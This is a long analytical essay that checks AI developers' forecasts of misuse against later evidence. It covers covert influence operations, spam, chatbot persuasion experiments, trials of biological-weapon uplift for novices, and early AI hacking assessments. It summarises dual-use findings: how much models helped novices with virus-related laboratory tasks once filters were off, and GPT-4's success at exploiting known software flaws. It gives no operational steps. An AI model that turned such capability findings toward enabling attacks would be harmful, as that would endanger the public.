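*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3, lists six examples of harmful uses: misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and false stories that trick people into giving something away. Many of these require decent writing, so a model that can produce it should make them easier. Readers already struggled to tell several paragraphs of GPT-3's writing from a person's, which the paper called "a concerning milestone".

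OpenAI's GPT-3 researchers didn't expect much misuse soon. On the forums they had watched since GPT-2, they had found fewer experiments with misuse than in 2019, and none that succeeded. They judged that people with low or moderate skill posed no immediate threat, though more reliable models could change that. Professional threat analysts told them that state-backed groups had not visibly changed their methods, and that language models might not yet be worth a large investment. The researchers noted that a propaganda bot that writes nonsense 1% of the time still needs a person to check its posts. They suspected that someone would eventually build models consistent enough to interest malicious people.

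When it launched its API, OpenAI (2020) promised to cut off customers who used it for harassment, spam, radicalization or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). It reviewed each application before launch, and it listed limits on text length among the features that made an application safer.

### What OpenAI found by 2022

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) is unusual because it compares the misuse a developer expected with the misuse it found. OpenAI had designed its rules and monitoring around the risks it anticipated, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its programming model. It had since stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some of these, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, had featured less in its early assessments.

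OpenAI had named spam in 2020, in both the GPT-3 paper and the API rules, but underrated how common it would be. Neither listed racist role-play. OpenAI had mostly imagined people who wanted to deceive others, and someone acting out a fantasy with a chatbot may not be trying to deceive anybody.

"Not immediate" also seems too optimistic, since hundreds of attempts came within two years. But OpenAI didn't say how many succeeded, how many were serious, or how many involved spam, politics or something else. It said it was looking for ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year, though the post contained none.

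OpenAI also capped the length of GPT-3's output. Earlier influence operations had employed people to write long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI assumed that long text was the danger. A pilot study of longer text then showed that the restrictions had little effect on how often people broke the rules. A cap of a few hundred words doesn't stop someone from generating 500 comments of 30 words each, and an advertisement for a fake cure fits in a paragraph. OpenAI came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk.

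### The 2023 forecast about propaganda

The fullest forecast of political misuse, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), came out in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. Researchers from OpenAI, Georgetown University and the Stanford Internet Observatory wrote it after gathering 30 experts for a workshop in 2021. They made "a high confidence judgment that language models will be useful for influence operations", which are covert or deceptive efforts to sway a target audience's opinions, though they thought the exact use was unclear.

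Part of their case was a simple calculation of cost. Suppose a propagandist pays staff an hourly wage w, and each can write L_h posts an hour. Then n posts cost n·w/L_h. With a language model, the staff only review drafts, at L_r an hour, but just a fraction p of the drafts are usable, so they must review n/p of them at a cost of n·w/(p·L_r). If running the model costs almost nothing, the model is cheaper whenever

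L_r / L_h > 1/p.

If one draft in five is usable, the model saves labor as long as a person can review more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post. The human checker discussed in the GPT-3 paper therefore slows the operation but doesn't necessarily make it uneconomic.

Lower costs, they argued, would attract more propagandists and help firms that sell propaganda as a service. Networks of fake accounts would also be harder to detect, because platforms often catch them posting identical text and a model can word every post differently. Quality would improve most for propagandists who don't know the language or culture of their targets. An experiment gave some support for this. Researchers sent over 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students, and on some topics the legislators replied to both at indistinguishable rates.

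Goldstein and colleagues also described narrative laundering, in which propagandists get respectable outlets to republish their claims. Russian military intelligence had tried this with invented journalists, until an editor noticed that the journalists' articles plagiarised one another. With a language model, propagandists would not need to plagiarise or hire real writers who might ask questions.

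They themselves say a propagandist needs a model, access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience that believes it. The cost formula is weak because it covers only the cost of producing the text, not of influencing anyone with it. If the hard part is getting anyone to read the posts, halving the price of a post changes little.

### The operations OpenAI has exposed

OpenAI began publishing reports on such operations in 2024. It rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far it spreads beyond its own accounts. A category 2 operation is active on several platforms, but few real people engage with it.

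| OpenAI's report | Operation | Rating out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations, from China, Iran, Israel and Russia | None above 2 |
| October 2024 | A network that included an outlet called Newstop Africa | 3 |
| June 2026 | Two clusters linked to China | 1 and 2 |
| August 2026 | A fake Russian think tank, the International Burke Institute | Low end of 3 |
| October 2026 | Iranian accounts posing as journalists | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |
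| October 2026 | A Russian front organisation in Latin America | 5 |

By October 2026 the total had reached 30 influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Few had rated above 1 or 2 (Johnson, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, 2026). Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) called most of the first five "feckless".

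The Newstop Africa case suggests that even the higher ratings can overstate an operation's impact. OpenAI had given the operation a 3, largely because it appeared to have partnered with other organisations. By August 2025, Newstop Africa's main account on X had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its YouTube videos averaged about 5,100 views, but OpenAI found no sign that people shared them or the press cited them.

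OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described the Burke Institute, whose website claimed famous people as its experts and published an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT for social media posts promoting the site, but not for its articles. Most of the posts got few views.

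The two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 did better. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. They used ChatGPT to polish long articles and draft pitches to editors. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. This is close to the narrative laundering that Goldstein and colleagues had predicted. OpenAI thought the operators looked like a commercial firm working for hire, which would fit another of Goldstein and colleagues' predictions. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, but hardly anyone responded.

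OpenAI's second guess about length did not hold up well either. In 2022 it shifted its concern from long articles to short posts, but the most successful case of AI-written propaganda it later found depended on long articles. The length cap had failed to reduce rule-breaking in general, but the worry behind it was reasonable.

The Russian operation is the only one OpenAI has rated 5. Its operators posed as education officials in Lima and, by their own account, told schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom Russian propaganda often invokes. Stories about the events appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and some included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. In Bolivia, the group released a fake recording of a water company employee saying the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government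 had to deny it.

It is much less clear that AI made this operation successful. In most cases OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to create campaign material. They used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, but also to draft fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Their think tank, the Social Research Center, published more than 60 articles, many based on original research by people in Latin America who apparently didn't know that they were working for Russians. Goldstein and colleagues had expected models to spare propagandists the risk of hiring real people, but these propagandists hired people anyway. OpenAI wrote that the two October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

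### What these reports cannot see

OpenAI sees only what people do with its own service. In July 2026 the research group All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that Politology, a Russian influence network, had paid for both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026). A group can also run a downloadable model on its own computers, where no developer can see how it is used. OpenAI caught thirty operations in two and a half years, or one a month. If that was half of all operations, there were 60, and if it was a tenth, there were 300. Nobody outside those groups knows what share OpenAI catches.

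The known operations probably overrepresent careless operators, because one who asks ChatGPT to write status reports for the boss is easier to identify than one who asks for a neutral article on trade. OpenAI observed that minor uses of AI can expose a whole operation. So even if the prediction that AI would make propaganda harder to discover was wrong for the known operations, it may be right for those that remain undiscovered.

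Impact is hard to measure even when OpenAI finds an operation. In one case, OpenAI rated the public posts at the low end of category 2 but said it had too little evidence to assess the group's social engineering and other covert activity. In another, which it called "Uncle Spam", OpenAI could not tell whether some accounts' thousands of followers were real. Operators' own claims aren't reliable evidence either, since the Russian operators in Latin America took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

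Publicity is also a poor guide to actual misuse. In June 2024, a post went viral that seemed to expose a Russian troll account whose ChatGPT credits had run out. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) concluded that the error message in the post was fake and could not have come from the company's models. The person behind the fake was probably in the United States.

OpenAI also has a stake in what it reports. It wants to build data centres, and one of the June 2026 operations tried to exploit American opposition to them. CyberScoop noted that the company is "not a neutral party", but added that OpenAI had not claimed that foreigners were driving the opposition. Low ratings would help OpenAI show that its product does little damage, though the rating of 5 in October suggests that it is willing to publish high ones too.

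### The 2024 elections, and ordinary crime

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing that the ability of AI models to manipulate and persuade people was among his greatest concerns, with an election due the following year.

The evidence from 2024 is mostly reassuring. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 political deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) from elections around the world. About half had no deceptive intent, and they argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Like OpenAI's reports, these counts include only content that somebody recognised as AI, which is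 much easier for a strange video than for a well-written comment.

Criminals and spammers adopted AI faster. OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, covered ten cases, including a likely job scam from Cambodia, spam comments apparently from the Philippines and deceptive employment schemes. The February 2026 cases included romance scams and fake legal services, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns*. These case studies show that the misuse exists, but not how common it is.

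The use of AI in spam has been measured better. Researchers at Columbia University and the security company Barracuda studied malicious emails that Barracuda had caught. They estimated that by April 2025 language models wrote about half of the spam, compared with about 14% of the emails that impersonate a boss or supplier to steal money. Detectors of AI text make mistakes, but the researchers could check theirs on emails from before ChatGPT, which people had almost certainly written. The estimate doesn't show whether people lose more money to spam as a result. A spammer who uses ChatGPT to correct the grammar of an email they would have sent anyway raises the share of AI-written spam but may not increase losses.

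### Persuasion

Most of these forecasts reflect a fear that a machine could change people's minds better than people can. In October 2023 Altman predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Two months later OpenAI made persuasion one of four categories in its safety framework, alongside hacking, biological and other weapons, and models acting on their own. A model was rated medium on persuasion if its writing changed beliefs about as well as typical human writing. In August 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o, then its main model, barely medium on persuasion and low on the other three.

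In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks for catastrophic risk. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse like the ones above. This argument concerns which team and policy should handle persuasion, not whether models are persuasive. Evidence since then shows that they can be quite persuasive.

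*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports the largest experiment, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual had much less effect, although tailored propaganda had been one of the main worries in 2023. The most persuasive set-up shifted people's agreement by about 16 points on average. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

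*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested whether models could change voters' views of real candidates. Before the 2024 US election, about 2,300 Americans talked with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters almost 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, more than political advertisements usually do. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

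The participants in both studies had agreed to take part and sat through a conversation, whereas the operations in OpenAI's reports rarely got anyone to read their posts. That explains how models can be so persuasive in experiments while AI propaganda does so badly online, and it suggests that the larger danger is a persuasive chatbot that people already choose to talk to. OpenAI's framework no longer has a threshold for persuasion, so it makes no threshold claim that these experiments could test.

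### Four verdicts

The forecasts did much better on what people would do than on how much it would matter.

| Question | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of misuse | Borne out, except for racist role-play | Spam, scams and covert propaganda all appeared |
| Volume | Optimistic error for spam; cannot be scored for propaganda | OpenAI's 2022 review; no count of hidden operations |
| Effect | Pessimistic error for the 2024 elections; cannot yet be scored for persuasion in general | Meta's figures, the 78 deepfakes, low Breakout ratings |
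| Timing | Optimistic error for amateurs in 2020; borne out for propagandists | Hundreds of attempts by 2022; 30 operations since 2024 |

Altman's concern about elections looks overstated. He tied it to a particular election, and many people looked for the harm but found little. OpenAI's bans don't explain this, because a determined group could have used other models. Altman gave no probability, so a defender could still say that he predicted nothing. Goldstein and colleagues were more careful in 2023. They correctly said that models would be useful to propagandists. They also said that models could make campaigns more effective, but they gave no date, and the question remains open. The two October 2026 cases are some evidence that models will make campaigns more effective, although AI contributed less to the more successful one.

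## How well did developers foresee help with biological weapons?

Biological attacks are too rare for a count of them to test developers' forecasts, so the useful evidence comes from experiments that compare people who have an AI model with people who don't. AI companies based their warnings partly on small experiments of this kind, and independent researchers have since run larger ones.

### The forecasts and the precautions

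In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned a US Senate subcommittee that AI could help people carry out biological attacks. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) describes a six-month study that Anthropic ran with biosecurity experts. Some steps in causing biological harm require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and the study tested whether AI models could supply it. They supplied some of it, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that, without guardrails, models would "fill in all the missing pieces" in two to three years, giving many more people the technical ability to carry out a large attack.

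He based this forecast on the growth in training inputs. Developers were using 2 to 5 times as many chips each year, the chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and training methods were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 8,000 times over the forecast period. This growth is a good reason to expect that models would know far more biology by 2026, but it is weak evidence of how much of that knowledge an untrained person could use.

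OpenAI's forecasts were vaguer about time. The "on the cusp" statement comes from its *Deep research system card* of February 2025, which adds that OpenAI expected its models to cross the threshold "in the near future". In April, the *o3 and o4-mini system card* stated that neither model reached High, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help. By June, OpenAI expected its upcoming models to reach High, according to *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* (Jackson, 2025).

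Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models, including filters that block dangerous biological answers as the model writes them. Its policy requires these protections once a model can "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections, but "could not rule out" the need because of the model's test results. It said it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

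OpenAI made a very similar decision in July about ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the model as High but says OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together push a model over it. In August, the *GPT-5* system card used the same wording for OpenAI's next main model.

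These precautionary statements are hard to score because they describe the companies' uncertainty. If Opus 4 later proved harmless, it would still be true that Anthropic could not rule out the danger in May 2025. The precautions also can't confirm earlier forecasts. OpenAI predicted that its models would soon reach High, then treated one as High without definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

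### What the companies had measured

In the first large trial, published in January 2024, OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with some biology training to work out on paper how someone might create a biological threat. Some had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. Students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher for accuracy and 0.41 points higher for completeness. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they could have been due to chance.

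Anthropic ran a laboratory test the same year in which eight people did basic tasks. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no sign that Claude helped. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that practical skill, usually learned by working alongside an expert, might be less of a barrier than many had thought. It also acknowledged that the test was too small to show much about uplift.

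The trials that influenced the May decision tested only written plans. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used the internet, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. In March, before Opus 4 came out, Anthropic had written that even the best plan from its trials contained mistakes that would make it fail in reality. The Future of Life Institute listed no such trial for any of the six other developers it reviewed in July 2025. One of them was OpenAI, whose GPT-4 study was by then eighteen months old.

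Most of the remaining evidence came from tests of the models themselves. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on it, even though the experts were answering questions in their own specialities. Within a year, Claude went from scoring below the experts to comfortably above them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that on most public multiple-choice tests in this area, models were mostly behind the experts in early 2023 but have since passed them and approached full marks.

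OpenAI's own tests had more mixed results. In February 2025, its deep research model scored up to 62% on virology troubleshooting questions, compared with a human average of 40%. But when the model had to find errors in published laboratory protocols and explain them in its own words, its best score was 28%, while the median scientist scored 42%. Experts who tried the model thought it would not fully enable the average novice to make a biological weapon.

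For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI asked seven experts to spend three to five hours with a version that didn't refuse requests. They expected it to be most helpful to graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They said inexperienced people would still need practical skill and judgement, and that some of the model's wrong details could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. The experts' doubts about novices turned out to be a better guide than the exam scores.

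### Eight weeks in a laboratory

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a nonprofit called Active Site was in the middle of the largest laboratory trial of AI uplift so far (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Everyone took a four-hour class on using chatbots. The researchers then randomly gave 77 people the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and gave the other 76 the internet alone.

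The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. They had an equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from, and the team had registered its plan before starting. Anthropic co-sponsored the study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that was one of the funders. Funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

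The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about three times in four (P = 0.759).

The AI group did better on most of the smaller measures. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group got there about six days sooner. The other three gaps in its favour were 82% against 78%, 18% against 12%, and 10% against 7%. On the remaining task it was slightly behind, at 16% against 18%. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into steps, more people in the AI group completed 21 of the 22. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives 16 of 17.)

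Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped modestly, though it may have made success slightly less likely.

The way people used the models may explain some of this. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded a photo to a model. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Heavier users of AI were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became surer that it would have helped.

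### Why a rate near 5% says so little

The trial's main weakness is that hardly anyone finished, which limited its statistical power, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, or roughly 14 finishers against 31, a difference the trial would very likely have detected. Instead, five people finished without AI and four finished with it.

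So few participants finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If five people in the internet group finished, about 13 in the AI group would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Its chance of detecting a tripling of the odds was 73%.

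The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but almost none against a moderate one. Active Site points out that with about 6% of participants succeeding, one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

### A large gain on the computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices with many of the same models and found a much bigger effect. They gave 57 people difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten were from fields such as English and philosophy, and they alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and most did one long task, either with AI or without it.

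AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about three and a half times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. About 90% of the people with AI gave no sign that the models' safeguards had hindered them.

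Both studies can be right, because they measure different things. The computer study only required correct answers, so a novice could succeed by passing on what the model wrote, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score better. In the laboratory, people had to carry out the advice, notice when something had gone wrong, and recognise bad advice. Novices are poor at recognising bad advice. On the task where the AI group fell behind, the models often gave wrong recommendations, and people with AI asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

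Small gains also compound when a person must complete several tasks in a row. Suppose a novice has a 40% chance of success at each of three tasks, and AI raises this to 45%. The chance of completing all three rises from 6.4% to 9.1%, an increase of about 1.4 times. Hong and colleagues estimated a similar increase, and their trial would probably have missed one of that size.

In one of the computer tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper, and the advantage of AI disappeared. People scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. The researchers suspect that having the paper changed the task from finding the right source to reading it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others. If their explanation is right, the models helped mostly by finding and organising knowledge, the part of Amodei's forecast that came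 true fastest.

Neither study shows what a determined attacker could do. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, but an attacker could spend far longer than eight weeks and learn to use the models better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Outsiders expected more too

Before anyone knew the result, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table gives the share of novices each group expected to finish all three core tasks.

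| | Internet alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| The trial's designers | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI companies, virologists and superforecasters all expected AI to help more than it measurably did. The companies had published no percentages, so we can't compare the size of their error with the outsiders'. The cause is more likely something all the groups shared, such as having seen models beat experts on written tests, than companies exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful. The virologists and superforecasters had no product to sell and still expected too much.

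The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, mostly because they overestimated novices in general. But they expected AI to improve the success rate by a third, which is close to the trial's pooled estimate. The superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate. Too few people finished for the trial to rule out a doubling, so the superforecasters' error may be smaller than it looks. The forecasting groups were also small, and Parry and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from a single trial.

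The result made the forecasters slightly less worried. They had estimated the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also estimated the risk if a future trial found that 25% of novices finished with AI and 5% without, and the median was still only 0.7%. They apparently thought that novices' lack of laboratory skill was just one of several obstacles to an AI-assisted disaster.

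### Did the published tests support the companies' conclusions?

Some critics made the opposite complaint, that the companies were too quick to say their models were not yet dangerous. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025) reviewed the biology tests that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published. OpenAI concluded that o3 was below its High threshold, although o3 matched or beat experts on most of the reported tests. OpenAI did not explain how the scores supported this conclusion or what score would have changed it. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in this area after reporting six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold and repeatedly noted that it was weaker than Opus 4, but Stein-Perlman points out that a weaker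 model can still be dangerous.

He also argued that the companies got less out of their models than a determined user would. His clearest example comes from AI research tasks rather than biology. METR had scored one of Anthropic's models at 0.51 on a set of tasks, but Anthropic later reported 0.21 for the same model on those tasks. Anthropic said that the scores weren't directly comparable but didn't explain why. OpenAI acknowledges in both of its system cards that the test results are a lower bound on what the models can do.

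One reader replied that the companies' high bar for calling a model dangerous makes sense if written tests are a poor guide to how useful a model is in practice, though Anthropic should still have explained itself. Active Site's result partly supports this reply. Its participants had access to both o3 and Gemini 2.5, but the models did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. The companies' conclusions about those models therefore look roughly right, although the evidence they published didn't establish them.

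METR, one of whose researchers worked on the trial, explains why this has become harder. While models scored below experts on written biology tests, a low score was good evidence that a model was safe. Models now beat the experts on most of these tests, and a high score doesn't show whether a model is dangerous, so companies need trials with people. A serious trial takes much longer than the few days or weeks a company has between finishing a model and releasing it. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year, and four frontier models came out while it was running.

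Money is less of an obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million that METR gives for one leading set of written tests. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests companies run for every release. It also recommends building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to develop. On this view, Anthropic and OpenAI were right to act in 2025, whatever the trial later found. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* gives much the same reason for adding protections while the company was still investing in laboratory studies of novices.

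### Novices or experts?

Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to study. Experts know what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one, so they should benefit from a model long before beginners do. The thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI used in 2025 were about people with little training. If experts benefit first, a company that waits for proof that novices benefit from its model will notice the danger late. Past attackers also tended to have training. Graduates led the biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and a US government scientist probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

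The usual argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill on a huge scale if they could. The United States would then have about 300 such people, but an expected 0.2 among its roughly 200,000 biologists with doctorates. The two groups would pose equal risk only if an expert were 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. That could be true, because a novice's chance may be close to zero. But if so, a model that gave novices a small chance could matter more than one that made experts somewhat faster, so the argument supports studying both groups.

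All the evidence on experts so far comes from written tasks. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts gained more from GPT-4 than students did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a trial in which biologists with doctorates planned how to reconstruct a virus. Those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. In Anthropic's 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, biologists with the model got 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those without it, but none of the plans was fully workable. Laboratory trials with experts would be harder to run, because experts differ far more from one another than beginners do. One solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare the results.

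### The forecasts in late 2026

| Claim | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023: a "substantial risk" that models fill in "all the missing pieces" in two to three years | Models passed virologists on written tests by 2025; novices gained little in the laboratory that summer | Borne out for knowledge; pessimistic error for practical help at two years; cannot be scored at three |
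| OpenAI, February 2025: "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and over the line "in the near future" | Large gains on the computer, modest and uncertain ones in the laboratory | Cannot be scored, because "meaningfully" has no agreed size |
| OpenAI, April 2025: o3 and o4-mini do not reach High | Novices with these models did not finish more often | Borne out, on weak evidence |
| Anthropic, May 2025: "could not rule out" that Opus 4 needs stronger protections | The trial included Opus 4 and could not rule out a moderate effect | Borne out as a statement of uncertainty |
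| OpenAI, July 2025: no "definitive evidence", but treated as High | No trial of novices using ChatGPT agent in a laboratory | Cannot be scored |

Guardrails don't explain why Amodei's forecast looked wrong after two years, because the laboratory trial switched the models' filters off. His wording makes the forecast harder to call wrong, since a "substantial risk" might mean a 20% chance, and an event with a 20% chance usually doesn't happen. Still, he urged senators to base policy on the forecast, and he would presumably have been surprised in 2023 to learn that novices using 2025 models would finish the trial's tasks no more often than novices using a search engine.

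The third year is harder to judge. His deadline passed in July 2026, and by then models were much more capable than those Active Site had tested. Anthropic had also become more confident in its conclusions. In February 2026 it rated the overall risk from known biological and chemical weapons as very low, partly because of filters that it disclosed in August had not covered all of its traffic. For some newer models, it argues by comparison with earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, begins its threshold assessment by noting that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on sale. That is reasonable as long as the assessment of Claude Fable 5 was sound, but any mistake in it would carry over to Claude Opus 5.

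After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 7% of novices with AI to finish if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. A trial of the same size would almost certainly miss changes this small. The researchers would need about 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of telling 11% from 6.6%. They would need far fewer if they scored the separate steps, where about half the participants succeed and a real difference is easier to detect.

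## How well did developers foresee AI-assisted hacking?

Forecasts about hacking are easier to test than forecasts about biological weapons because criminals and spies attack computers every day. Breaking into a practice network is also much closer to a real attack than answering questions about viruses is to making one. But a developer can correctly predict a model's abilities and still misjudge the damage, which also depends on who uses the model and how quickly defenders fix their software.

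### OpenAI's ratings from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI was reassuring at first. In GPT-4's March 2023 system card, it wrote that the model was no better than existing tools at exploiting software flaws and worse at finding new ones. In February 2024, after closing accounts it linked to five state-backed hacking groups, it judged that GPT-4 offered such groups little beyond what they could get from tools without AI.

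OpenAI's 2023 assessment underrated GPT-4's skill with known security flaws but was right about new ones. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and colleagues at the University of Illinois connected GPT-4 to ordinary tools such as a web browser and tested it on 15 real flaws that were already public. Given the published description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15, while standard security scanners exploited none. Without the descriptions, it exploited only one. The sample is small, but skill with known flaws matters because many system owners are slow to install fixes.

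OpenAI's later ratings rose quickly.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's conclusion about hacking |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | No better than existing tools |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Low |
| February 2025 | Deep research | Medium |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High, without definitive evidence |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical |

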